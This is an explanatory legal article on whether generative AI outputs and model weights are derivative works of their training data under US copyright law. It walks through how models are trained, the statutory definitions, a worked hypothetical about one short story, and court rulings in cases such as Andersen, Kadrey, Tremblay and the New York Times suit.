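# Are a model's outputs derivative works of its training data?

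## Background: works, datasets, models and outputs

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or code in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers train a model by running a very large collection of existing material through a program and adjusting the program until it produces material of the same kind. Much of this training data is under copyright, which gives authors control over copying and adapting their work. In the United States, that control extends to "derivative works", such as translations, film versions and other adaptations. Since early 2023, artists, authors, AI companies and law professors have argued over whether a model's outputs are derivative works of its training data.

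The question of whether a model's outputs are derivative works of its training data combines four separate questions, which people on both sides confuse with one another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model is made and of two definitions in the copyright statute.

### From a work to an output

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain that starts with creative works such as books, pictures and software. Somebody converts these into data, meaning digital files in standard formats. Training takes many files, so somebody (not always the company that builds the model) gathers them into a training dataset, and each item in it is a training example. A developer then chooses a design for the model and runs a training algorithm over the dataset. The result is a base model, which the same company or another one can fine-tune by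 training it further on a smaller dataset. Somebody then builds the model into a product such as ChatGPT, which generates an output when a user types a prompt. Developers also rate outputs and adjust the model in response.

Training datasets are very large. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which Google researchers trained a language model on more than two billion documents. About four million of those were books, which made up roughly a fifth of the dataset by size. (The report is a pre-publication version. The Office says on its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page that it will publish a final version and expects no substantive changes.) Developers usually filter the material and sometimes abridge, rewrite or reorganise it, so a dataset may contain adaptations before training starts.

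A neural network, the kind of program behind generative AI, is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable values, which training changes. The Office gives the example of 2x + 5, which has the structure ax + b, with a = 2 and b = 5. Changing the values to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same input. A modern model has billions of these values, called weights. They start out random, so before training the model turns any input into noise.

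A training step changes the model's weights slightly. The Office's example is a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index number, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The software compares these predictions with what Austen wrote and adjusts the weights to make her tokens slightly more probable, such as "people" after "There are few", and so on to the end of the example. In symbols, the step raises log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …, where t₁, t₂, t₃ are the tokens in order. The next batch might include Lemony Snicket's "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", which would make "sights" more probable after "There are few".

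Each training step therefore makes a small change spread across the weights, and later steps change them again. Some models can still recite passages from their training data, although the aim of training is a general model of language that also handles sentences nobody has written yet.

To produce an output, a model makes predictions as it does in training, but its parameters are not adjusted. It gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the choice is usually partly random, one prompt can yield many outputs. Diffusion image models work differently in detail. In training, they learn to predict the random noise that a developer has added to a captioned picture. They can then turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture.

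In both cases the output depends on the prompt, the weights and chance, and the system does not look anything up in the training dataset. The exception is retrieval, where a product fetches documents from a database or the web and passes them to the model with the prompt. An output can then draw heavily on an article that was never in the training dataset, which is a separate copyright problem.

### Derivative works and compilations

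Section 101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". This includes translations, musical arrangements, dramatizations, films, abridgments and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Editorial revisions and annotations also qualify if, as a whole, they amount to an original work.

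A compilation is a work formed by "the collection and assembling of preexisting materials ..." that are selected, coordinated or arranged so that the whole is an original work of authorship. Under the statute, compilations include collective works, such as anthologies, encyclopedias and magazine issues, whose parts are themselves independent works.

The House of Representatives committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act distinguished compilations from derivative works in a report that appears alongside section 103 in the U.S. Code. A compilation selects and organises existing material, whether or not copyright could ever cover the individual items. A derivative work recasts or adapts existing work of a kind that copyright can cover, such as a novel or a song. The committee acknowledged some overlap between the two.

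Under section 103(b), copyright in a compilation or a derivative work "extends only to the material contributed by the author of such work". A translator, for example, owns the wording of the translation but gains no rights in the plot. The committee called this point "commonly misunderstood", and it still seems to be misunderstood in arguments about AI datasets.

The statute uses the term "derivative work" in two ways. Making derivative works is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, along with copying, distribution, public performance and public display. An author who complains that a model's output derives from her novel is relying on that right. A derivative work can also have its own copyright in whatever its maker added, which would matter to a company hoping to own a model's output.

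### Two layers of copyright in one dataset

An anthology of poems can involve several copyrights. Each poet (or the poet's publisher) owns the copyright in a poem. The editor may own a separate copyright in the anthology, but it covers only the choice and arrangement of the poems. The editor can enforce that copyright against someone who copies the whole book. To stop someone from reprinting a single poem, the editor would also need to hold the rights in that poem.

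A training dataset can have the same two layers of copyright, on a far larger scale. The copyrights in the individual works may belong to many thousands of people. There may also be a copyright in the collection, if whoever assembled it made sufficiently original choices.

A dataset may lack either layer of copyright, the lower one in the individual works or the upper one in the collection as a whole. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two book collections, Books1 and Books2, whose contents it never published. The plaintiffs in *Silverman v. OpenAI, Inc* (2023) estimated that Books1 held about 63,000 titles and inferred from its size that it came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of books whose copyright has expired. They estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many. If they were right, Books1 has no lower layer, while Books2 has an enormous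 one. Whether either collection has an upper layer depends on how OpenAI picked the books.

Section 103(a) withholds protection from any part of a work that uses copyrighted material unlawfully. The House committee gave two examples. An unauthorised translation of a novel could have no copyright at all, but the owner of a poetry anthology with one unauthorised poem could still sue someone who copied the whole book. Protection is not lost if the law excuses the use, for instance as fair use. A developer's copyright in a scraped collection may therefore depend on whether the scraping was lawful.

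### The four questions

A model's output or its weights might be derivative, and either might derive from a single work or from the dataset as a whole.

| Question | Who would hold the right | What would have to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output a derivative of a single work? | The owner of that work | Its original wording, imagery or structure |
| Are the weights a derivative of a single work? | The owner of that work | The same expression, in the form of numbers |
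| Is the output a derivative of the dataset? | Whoever compiled the dataset | The compiler's original selection, coordination or arrangement |
| Are the weights a derivative of the dataset? | Whoever compiled the dataset | The same selection or arrangement, in the form of numbers |

A hypothetical case shows how works, datasets, models and outputs differ. Suppose an editor picks 500 sonnets about the sea out of several thousand, arranges them by weather, and trains a small model on them. The poets have given the editor permission to collect their poems but nothing more. A user asks for a sonnet about a harbour, and the model produces one whose first eight lines match a sonnet by a living poet.

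The poet has a good argument about that output. The editor has a very poor one, because the editor wrote none of the eight lines and would have to show that one fourteen-line poem carries over the choice or order of 500 poems. If nobody ever asks for a harbour, there is no output to complain of, but the poet can still ask whether the weights contain her sonnet, and whether a company that distributes the weights is distributing her poem. The editor can ask about the weights too, if a rival copies the file. All 500 sonnets shaped the weights, but that alone doesn't show that the weights preserve the editor's selection.

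The table leaves out the question that has drawn most of the litigation, whether developers may copy works to train on them. The U.S. Copyright Office treats that copying separately from the weights and the outputs. It concludes that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works "clearly" implicates the right of reproduction, since developers download works, move them between storage systems and convert them to other formats. Most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. The main defence is fair use, under which courts weigh four factors to decide whether to excuse unlicensed copying. A company could lose on fair use even if none of its outputs were derivative works, or win and still face a good claim over an output that repeats most of someone's short story.

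### Where the argument started

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the makers of several image generators, including Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. In their complaint, which Stability AI later attached to a filing in *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Inc.* (2023), the artists called Stable Diffusion a "complex collage tool". They claimed that a diffusion model stores a compressed copy of every training image and draws on particular images to assemble each output, so every output derives from those images.

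The artists' whole argument depends on that description of the technology. It is a much stronger claim than saying that a model can reproduce some of its training images, and it fits badly with a process that starts from noise and uses no stored pictures. The artists also merged the question of whether the outputs are derivative works with the question of whether the products are, because their complaint defines "Derivative Work" as the outputs "as well as the AI Image Products themselves".

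Six months later the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI over its language models. Their complaint in *Silverman v. OpenAI, Inc.* claimed that the models were derivative works because they "cannot function without the expressive information extracted from Plaintiffs' works" and retained in the models. In a separate paragraph, it claimed that "every output of the OpenAI Language Models is an infringing derivative work" because the outputs rely on that same information.

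As evidence, the plaintiffs attached summaries of their books written by ChatGPT and argued that only a model trained on the books could have produced them. This inference is weak for a celebrity memoir, because a model could learn its contents from detailed reviews and interviews. A summary can also show knowledge of a book without repeating any of its wording.

The claim about outputs depends on the statutory phrase "based upon". If helping to shape the weights were enough, a letter to a landlord drafted with ChatGPT would be a derivative of Silverman's memoir and of every other book in the dataset. A federal court in California was not persuaded by the same allegation in a parallel suit. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note, *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), the court wanted to see a particular output that was substantially similar to the plaintiffs' books.

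The question about the dataset as a whole arose from the terms of use that AI companies attach to their products, which Henderson and Lemley (2024) examined in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Several companies forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, although they trained their own models on material scraped from other people. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, asked what legal right supports these terms, since a copyright licence has little force without a copyright. They thought neither outputs nor weights were likely to qualify for copyright, mainly because no human writes them in the required sense. The remaining question was whether a company that had compiled its own dataset could claim the model or its outputs as derivatives of that compilation.

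They answered that an output is unlikely to be a derivative work of the dataset, even where copyright protects the dataset as a compilation. They wrote that models do not necessarily learn from datasets "holistically in the way compilation rights contemplate", because the influence of any one example can vary greatly.

They also doubted that a company would ever make the argument in court, even in the most favourable case, where it writes its own material and deliberately trains a model to memorize it. The company would be arguing that a model contains the works it was trained on, which is what the authors and artists suing the company are trying to prove.

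## The legal test for a derivative work, step by step

An author who claims that a model's output is a derivative work must prove ordinary copyright infringement. In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (1998), a dispute over extra levels for a computer game, the Ninth Circuit treated a work as derivative only if it would infringe had its maker taken the older material without permission. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, where authors and artists have filed many of the AI lawsuits.) The author must therefore show that she owns the copyright, that the defendant copied from her work, and that the copying took a substantial amount of her protected expression, meaning her original wording, imagery or structure, not her ideas or general style.

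### A story and three outputs

The example here is an invented short story of about 4,000 words called "The Return Half". A clerk at an island ferry sells the same man a return ticket every Friday. He never comes back on the boat, yet the next Friday he is at her window again. She starts writing down the dates in the back of a hymn book. One winter evening she follows him to the mainland, where he sits in a bus shelter and watches the house of his wife, who believes he drowned. Then he walks home across the sands at low tide. The following Friday the clerk sells him a one-way ticket.

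A company trains a language model on a huge collection of text that includes "The Return Half". Three users who have never heard of the story ask the model for fiction. One gets a story that opens with the first five paragraphs of "The Return Half", with four words changed, and then departs from it completely. We will call this the copied opening.

Another user gets a story about a cable car in the Alps. It shares no sentence with "The Return Half", but in it a man rides down to the valley every Friday and never rides back up. The cable car attendant notes the dates in a cookery book, follows him, and finds him watching the house of his wife, who thinks he died in an avalanche. He climbs home in the dark by a mule track, and the next week the attendant sells him a one-way ticket.

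The last user gets a quiet mystery about a lighthouse keeper who grows curious about a stranger on the beach. It shares the genre and some of the mood of "The Return Half", but none of the events.

### Ownership and copying in fact

Ownership is seldom hard to prove, and the answer is the same for all three outputs. Registering a work with the Copyright Office creates a presumption of ownership, which the game's owners relied on in *Micro Star*. American authors generally have to register before they can sue. If the writer signed her copyright over to a magazine, the claim belongs to the magazine.

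Copying in fact means that the defendant actually took something from the plaintiff's work. Two photographers who independently take near-identical pictures of the same bridge don't infringe each other's copyright. Sometimes a plaintiff has direct proof of copying, such as a witness or an admission. Without it, she has to show that the defendant had access to her work and that the two works are similar, as judges explained in a music case in Open Casebook's *Module 7*. Trivial similarities can be the best evidence, such as a repeated mistake or an invented street that a mapmaker put on a map to catch copyists. Courts will accept similarity without proof of access if it is too striking to be a coincidence.

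Copying need not be deliberate to infringe copyright. In *Copyright Liability for LLM Outputs*, Gervais, Shemtov and colleagues cite the case against George Harrison's publishing company, in which the court accepted that Harrison had copied a song unconsciously. An AI company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that nobody meant to reproduce a particular story.

For an AI output, access usually depends on whether the work was in the training dataset, and a developer that keeps its dataset secret may reveal this only under a court order. The prompt can also provide access. If a user pastes in all of "The Return Half" and asks for a Spanish translation, the result is a derivative work. The original need not have been in the training dataset, as Bracha (2024) observes in *Generating Derivatives* about a poem in the same position.

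Once access is established, the copied opening passes this step because nobody writes five matching paragraphs by accident. The cable-car story probably passes too. Fridays and lonely clerks prove little, but both stories also have the list of dates, the wife who thinks she is a widow and the single ticket at the end, all in the same order, which is hard to explain by chance.

The lighthouse story is no more similar to "The Return Half" than to thousands of other mysteries, so the writer's claim fails on the usual evidence. She could reply that the company admits to training on her story, and that training changed the weights that produced this output. That would prove that the company copied her story into a dataset, but not that the lighthouse story contains anything from hers.

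For decades the Ninth Circuit also let plaintiffs prove copying with less similarity if they had strong proof that the defendant had access to their work. The court dropped that rule in 2020, in a case about the opening of Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". The rule would have greatly helped authors suing AI companies, since a developer that trains on much of the public web has had access to nearly everything there.

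### Substantial similarity of protected expression

Judges confusingly use "substantial similarity" for two different things. It can mean similarity that helps to prove copying, which some courts call "probative" similarity to avoid confusion. It can also mean similarity great enough, and of the right kind, to make the copying unlawful. For example, a shared spelling mistake may be excellent proof that somebody copied a book, even though copyright doesn't protect the mistake itself.

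Courts in the Ninth Circuit use two tests to compare works for unlawful copying. Both date from a 1977 case in which the makers of a children's television show sued McDonald's over its costumed characters. The extrinsic test compares objective features, which for stories include plot, theme, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. Lawyers may call experts, and a judge can end the case at this stage if the works have too little in common. Under the intrinsic test, a jury compares the works' total concept and feel as ordinary readers or viewers would, without expert help.

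The extrinsic test originally compared the works' ideas, even though copyright doesn't protect ideas. The court later extended the test to expression, and judges must now separate protected from unprotected material before comparing the works. Bracha considers this filtering essential because without it a plaintiff could win by pointing to similarities in material that anyone is free to use.

Loeb & Loeb's *Randolph v. Dimension Films et al* (2009) describes a comparison of this kind. A writer of a science-fiction book sued over a film about a boy called Max, whose dream world echoes his father, his teacher and a school bully. The court compared the plots, characters, settings and other elements, found them very different, and concluded that the works had no substantial similarity in their protectable elements.

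The copied opening weighs against the company under both tests because the wording is the writer's own. Five paragraphs are a small part of 4,000 words, but courts consider a passage's importance as well as its length, and these paragraphs set up the whole puzzle.

The cable-car story is the only one worth taking to trial. It matches the writer's story in plot, sequence of events and main characters, but differs in setting and every line of dialogue. The company would say that the two stories share only the idea of a worker wondering about a passenger who never returns. The writer would answer that she claims the particular chain of incidents, down to the single ticket. Her argument is better, though a jury could find for the company.

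The lighthouse story matches only in genre, mood and a loose theme. Remote coasts, lonely people and mysterious strangers are stock material, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, and anyone may use them. A judge would probably dismiss this claim under the extrinsic test.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, uses an "ordinary observer" test. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a songwriter's case against Cole Porter, the court asked whether the defendant had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had wrongfully appropriated something belonging to the plaintiff. In a later case about printed fabric, Judge Learned Hand conceded that the test was vague and that decisions had to be ad hoc. An ordinary reader who read "The Return Half" last week would recognise the copied opening immediately, and the cable-car story by about its second page. The lighthouse story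 might remind her of it, but that isn't enough. Second Circuit judges can reject that claim without a trial when the evidence is overwhelming, as an opinion in Open Casebook's *Rights to Reproduce and Modify* explains.

Courts use a more technical test for software, because practical needs determine much of how a program is written. The usual test, abstraction-filtration-comparison, comes from the Second Circuit's 1992 decision in Computer Associates v. Altai. A court describes the original program at several levels, from individual instructions up to overall purpose. At each level it removes the elements copyright doesn't protect, such as steps that efficiency dictates, and then compares what remains with the allegedly infringing program. A company whose model writes code may have to defend its outputs under this test.

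The method illustrates the reasoning well, though courts don't use it on fiction. At the lowest level, "The Return Half" is a series of sentences. Above that it is a series of incidents, then a short plot summary, and at the top a quiet mystery. The copied opening matches it at the level of sentences, and the cable-car story matches it at the level of incidents. The lighthouse story matches it only at the top level, where filtering leaves nothing to compare.

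### What "based upon" requires

Over some forty years, judges have developed reasons to read the statute's phrase "based upon" more narrowly than its everyday meaning. In the everyday sense, the lighthouse story may well be based upon the training dataset, including "The Return Half."

One starting point is the House of Representatives committee's report on the 1976 Copyright Act. The committee wrote that a work infringes only if it includes "a portion of the copyrighted work in some form", and that a detailed commentary on a work, or a piece of music inspired by a novel, would not normally infringe.

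In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* infringed her musical play *Lokey from Maldemar*. She argued that she did not need to show substantial similarity under the derivative right. The Ninth Circuit called this argument frivolous and held that a work is not derivative unless its maker has substantially copied the earlier one.

The case closest to AI may be the Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992). Galoob sold the Game Genie, a device that sat between a Nintendo game cartridge and the console and replaced single values in the game's data, for instance to make a character invincible. The altered displays disappeared when the player switched off the console. Although the device was useless without Nintendo's games, the court held that the displays were not derivative works because they did not incorporate a protected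 work in any "concrete or permanent form".

Nintendo also argued that a $150 million market for the Game Genie showed that its displays must be fixed. The judges replied that people buy kaleidoscopes too, and pointing one at a painting doesn't necessarily create an unlawful derivative work. In her complaint against OpenAI, Sarah Silverman argued that the company's models are derivative works because they cannot function without information from the plaintiffs' books. The ruling weakens that argument, because the Game Genie couldn't function without Nintendo's games either.

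In *Micro Star*, the court read incorporation broadly enough to cover files that contained none of the original game's artwork. Micro Star sold a disc of 300 new levels that players had made for the shooting game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files were instructions for which pictures to put where, and the player's own copy of the game supplied the pictures. The judges compared the files with sheet music, which describes a tune exactly without making a sound, and accepted that as a concrete form. They held that the disc incorporated the game's story, in which a commando called Duke fights aliens in a ruined Los Angeles. They reasoned that the new levels were sequels, and that a book about Duke would infringe even with no pictures in it.

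The judges based their decision on the story shown on the screen. In a footnote, they added that the same files would not incorporate Duke's story if another game used them to tell a different one, about a mousy man killing saltshakers in a beige maze.

Bracha lists *Micro Star* among the decisions that found a derivative work without any incorporated expression. The court's own account is more convincing because a plot and a hero are expression too, but Bracha's objection shows how little expression a derivative work may need to incorporate.

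The latest of these rulings is the Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024). Rimini Street maintains Oracle's business software for Oracle's customers, and had written thousands of files that worked only with Oracle's programs. A trial judge had held that this alone made the files derivative. The appeal judges disagreed, relying on the statute's examples of derivative works. Translations, film adaptations and abridgments all reuse the original's expression, so the judges read "based upon" to require similar copying, whether literal, like lines of code, or nonliteral, like a plot. They sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that standard.

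On this reading, the copied opening incorporates the writer's work literally, and the cable-car story incorporates it nonliterally, much as the new levels incorporated Duke. The lighthouse story doesn't incorporate it at all.

If a derivative work must both incorporate protected expression and be substantially similar, it is hard to see what the derivative right adds to the right against copying. Bracha acknowledges this, and notes that a leading copyright treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, calls the derivative right superfluous. The House committee did distinguish the two rights, since an improvised performance can infringe the derivative right even if nobody records it. For saved text, though, the two rights mostly overlap, so the writer could call the copied opening a copy, a derivative work or both, usually with the same result.

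Courts also disagree about whether an infringing derivative must itself be original. The Ninth Circuit held that a company infringed the derivative right by mounting pictures on ceramic tiles and selling them, but the Seventh Circuit later decided the opposite for the same company. Under a strict originality requirement, an AI company might argue that an output with no human author can't be an infringing derivative. Gervais and colleagues call this a core issue for AI. The argument threatens the writer less than it seems to, because she could still sue for copying.

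### The broader reading

Several trial judges have rejected the claim that every AI output is a derivative work, but there are respectable arguments for reading the statute broadly. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, predicted in a 2022 article, "AI Derivatives", that the derivative right would become important in suits over AI. Later, he and Shemtov, another law professor, wrote with two executives of CCC, a company that sells copyright licences, that the statute's phrase "based upon" could loosely define machine learning, since a model's literary output is almost necessarily based upon its dataset. The phrase "one or more preexisting works" also supports a broad reading, because it allows a derivative work to have more than one source.

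Another argument appeals to the purpose of the derivative right. The copyright scholar Paul Goldstein has written that the right lets owners invest in a work with the returns from all its markets in mind. On this view, if training is a valuable use of "The Return Half", its author should be paid for it, even though nobody can find her story in the one about the lighthouse, because she contributed to the model that wrote it. Bracha, who rejects the argument, fairly describes it as every work throwing two cents into a pot, where the metal melts into a treasure that the company can spend.

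In 1986 courts in Texas and Ohio held that cassettes of independently written stories were infringing derivatives of a toy bear that could play them. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit had reached the same result for a chip that sped up the arcade game *Galaxian*, though it conceded that the statute "must be stretched" to cover it. Bracha also points to a 1998 case about a trivia book on a television show. The Second Circuit set aside its usual similarity test as unhelpful for works in different genres and looked instead at how much the book had taken and how important that material was. A plaintiff could cite such a ruling to argue for a lower threshold in derivative cases.

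Gervais and colleagues themselves give the best-known reply. They write that the definition "cannot literally mean what it says", because human authors also base nearly everything on works they have read or seen. A literal reading would make the writer of "The Return Half" an infringer of every ferry story she had enjoyed. The definition also makes no distinction between machines and people that would support reading it literally for one and more narrowly for the other.

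Gervais and colleagues are more cautious about what should replace the literal reading. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase by the examples that go with it, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Oracle*. But that rule normally applies to general words at the end of a list, and "based upon" comes before the list. Courts also may not use the rule to make general words meaningless. Gervais and colleagues leave room for some derivative works outside the list and mention pictures mounted on tiles, though those tiles carried somebody's entire picture.

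Bracha objects on more basic grounds. Copyright covers expression, and a model mostly extracts information about expression from its dataset, such as which words tend to follow which. A right over every valuable use of a work would let authors control that information by calling its use a derivative. He makes a similar point about outputs that resemble a work too little to infringe as copies. If they could infringe as derivatives, plaintiffs would have no reason to rely on the ordinary test.

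Bracha's objection is the hardest to answer, and it defeats the lighthouse claim. It is much weaker against the cable-car story, where a recognisable structure has carried over into the output. It also does not settle whether writers ought to be paid for training. That question arises separately from the dataset copies, and Congress could answer it without calling every output a derivative work.

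*Oracle* is persuasive support for the narrow reading, though some people have oversold it. *The Implications of Oracle v. Rimini for Generative AI*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry group, treats the ruling as defeating the claim that AI outputs as a category infringe the derivative right. The ruling binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, and it concerned support files, not training. Still, the Second Circuit said much the same in the 2015 Google Books case, describing derivative works as ordinarily ones that "re-present the protected aspects of the original work".

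### What the comparison presupposes

Courts developed these tests in disputes between one author and another, such as a playwright suing over a film. The plaintiff knew which work she objected to, and the judge could examine both. "The Return Half" is a simple example because its author can see all three outputs. A real writer would first have to find the cable-car story among an enormous number of outputs that only their users read, and the user who received it would have no reason to suspect that an original existed.

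A comparison also needs two things that a person can put side by side. An output can be compared this way, even though the same prompt may produce a different one another time. The weights can't, because a file of numbers has no plot or dialogue. A lawyer writing on the Mass Law Blog argues that after training, the original text no longer exists in the model in any recognizable form. That claim is too broad for models that can recite passages, but it explains why courts find the model harder to judge than its outputs.

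The tests also assume a simple history of copying. Harrison had heard one song, and the question was whether he had copied it in his own. For the copied opening and the cable-car story, a court can infer enough of the history from the output. But for the lighthouse story, training on "The Return Half" changed a great many of the model's weights very slightly, as did training on every other text in the collection, and no witness could say how much of any sentence came from it.

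## How courts have applied the test to model outputs

Plaintiffs suing AI companies in the United States have made two claims about outputs. The broader claim, the every-output theory, is that everything a model produces is a derivative work of everything in its training dataset. On that theory, the lighthouse story infringes "The Return Half", whose writer could sue without reading the lighthouse story. The narrower claim is that a particular output is too similar to a particular work, as with the copied opening. Judges in California rejected the every-output theory three times between October 2023 and February 2024. A judge in New York has since let claims about particular outputs go ahead.

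The theory that every output infringes every training example is attractive in a class action, where a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group, because it gives everyone whose work was in the dataset the same claim. If infringement requires similarity, somebody has to compare each book or picture with the outputs that resemble it.

All the rulings from 2023 to 2025 came on motions to dismiss, which defendants file before either side has presented evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The plaintiff still has to prove those allegations if the claim survives, and can often amend the complaint if it is dismissed.

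### The every-output theory in California

In the first case, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), three artists sued Stability AI in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court. Two of them had not registered their pictures with the Copyright Office, so only the cartoonist Sarah Andersen still had a copyright claim. Stability did not dispute that she had adequately alleged it copied her work for training, and that claim survived.

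The dispute over outputs mainly concerned DeviantArt, an online art community whose DreamUp app runs on Stable Diffusion. The artists argued that the model stores compressed copies of its training images, so "every hybrid image is necessarily a derivative work". But they also admitted in their complaint that an output was generally unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image" in the training data. DeviantArt argued that this admission ruled out substantial similarity.

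The artists replied that they did not need to prove substantial similarity. They relied on *Range Road*, a 2012 Ninth Circuit case about a bar that played copyrighted songs without a licence. The court had not required the music companies to prove it, because they had direct evidence of copying. The artists argued that they were in the same position, since the AI companies had copied Andersen's pictures whole for training.

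Judge William Orrick disagreed. Nobody had directly observed Stable Diffusion copying, and the artists had not explained what they meant by "compressed copies". He also found it implausible that all five billion training images were under copyright, or that every output relied on copyrighted images. He was "not convinced" that a derivative claim could survive without allegations of something like substantial similarity, even if the artists fixed these problems.

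Judge Orrick discussed a precedent in which a company had altered a photographer's pictures and combined them into collage advertisements, and he stressed that the pictures were "still recognizable." This was awkward for the artists, who had called Stable Diffusion a collage tool. He thought the companies had a strong case for dismissing the output theory permanently, but he let the artists amend their complaint, partly because they had also alleged that some outputs could be mistaken for fakes of their work.

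Three weeks later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, dismissed a similar claim in a four-page order, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). The authors argued that every output of Meta's LLaMA language models was an infringing derivative work. Since users prompt the models, they accused Meta of vicarious infringement, which makes a company liable for other people's infringement if it can control the infringement and profits from it. Judge Chhabria found that the complaint did not describe the contents of a single output. To win, the authors would have to prove that outputs incorporated some portion of their books. (He also dismissed a separate claim that the models themselves were derivative works.)

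His explanation of *Range Road* is the clearest of the three. Someone the music companies sent to the bar testified that the songs played there were the protected songs, and the bar's owners offered no evidence to the contrary. If they had shown that the songs played were meaningfully different from the protected ones, the case would have gone to trial, and the companies would have had to prove substantial similarity. The evidence of direct copying therefore concerned the same performance the companies were suing over.

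The authors, by contrast, relied on copying into a dataset to support a claim about outputs. Meta had not asked the judge to dismiss the claim over the training copies, so that claim continued.

In February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reached the same result in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which covered two nearly identical complaints, one by the novelist Paul Tremblay and one by Sarah Silverman and two other authors. She dismissed the vicarious infringement claim, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that any particular output was "substantially similar – or similar at all" to their books. She also rejected a claim that OpenAI had distributed their books without the authors' names and other copyright information, because calling every output a derivative work did not show that any output was a copy. OpenAI had not challenged the claim about training.

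The ChatGPT summaries attached to the complaints did not help because the plaintiffs offered them only as evidence of training and did not allege that the summaries were too similar to the books. Kevin Madigan, who argues for copyright owners in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, acknowledges that some plaintiffs in the early cases narrowed their complaints after judges rejected claims about outputs and derivative works.

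### The artists' amended complaint

The artists filed a new, longer complaint that added seven plaintiffs and another defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion. Judge Orrick refused to dismiss their copyright claims in August 2024 (*Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, 2024). The new complaint cited academic papers showing that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some training images, and included pictures that Midjourney and Runway's products had made when prompted with the artists' names. It also quoted Stability's chief executive, who had described compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. That can't be literally true, because two gigabytes is less than half a byte for each of five billion images.

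The companies argued again that the artists had not identified any output substantially similar to their registered works. This time Judge Orrick called the usual cases on substantial similarity "unhelpful", because the artists alleged that the products used their works in operation as well as in training. Whether similarity would be a hurdle for any derivative claim depended partly on evidence about how the products worked. He left that question for summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge can decide a claim without a trial if there is no real dispute about the important facts.

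Judge Orrick's ruling in the artists' case against Stability is the most encouraging one for supporters of a broad theory. He let the artists argue that Stability had induced its users to infringe, and accepted as a plausible inference that Stable Diffusion "by operation by end users creates copyright infringement". Taken alone, that phrase comes close to the theory that every output is a derivative work. But he did not hold that, and the artists had by then given him examples of similar outputs.

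He distinguished *Kadrey* because he found image generators and the allegations about them "materially different". The allegations did differ, since the authors suing Meta had described no outputs. The technological distinction is less convincing because language models can also reproduce some of their training data.

Judge Orrick applied a stricter standard to the claim that the companies had removed copyright information, such as signatures and captions, from the artists' pictures. He followed Judge Jon Tigar, who had held in a suit over GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, that such a claim requires an identical copy. The programmers' allegation in that case that Copilot often produced modified versions of their code was not enough. A federal court in Texas has rejected the identical-copy rule, and Judge Orrick acknowledged that the question was unsettled. In the Ninth Circuit's trial courts,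 a close imitation may therefore infringe copyright without violating the rule on copyright information.

### Particular outputs in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the complaint included more than 100 pages of examples of allegedly infringing outputs. The Daily News, another plaintiff, supplied dozens more.

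In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, refused to dismiss the newspapers' claims of contributory infringement, under which someone who knowingly helps another person infringe can also be liable. The newspapers had to allege that ChatGPT's users were infringing and that the companies knew about it. Stein found their examples sufficient, together with allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by AI users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). The opinion also dealt with time limits and copyright information. *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized the opinion for offering only narrow holdings and no clear standard.

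According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), the newspapers later dropped the contributory infringement claim addressed in this part of the ruling. They did so after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Judge Stein then refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories to replace the claim. *Cox* concerned who is liable for a user's infringement and did not change how courts decide whether an output is too similar to an article.

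Also in April 2025, a panel of federal judges sent about a dozen similar suits to Judge Stein's court, including the authors' suits from California. The authors, who now included Paul Tremblay and the Authors Guild, claimed in a combined complaint that OpenAI's outputs directly infringed their books. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claim, objecting that it made outputs a "separate, independent basis" for liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025).

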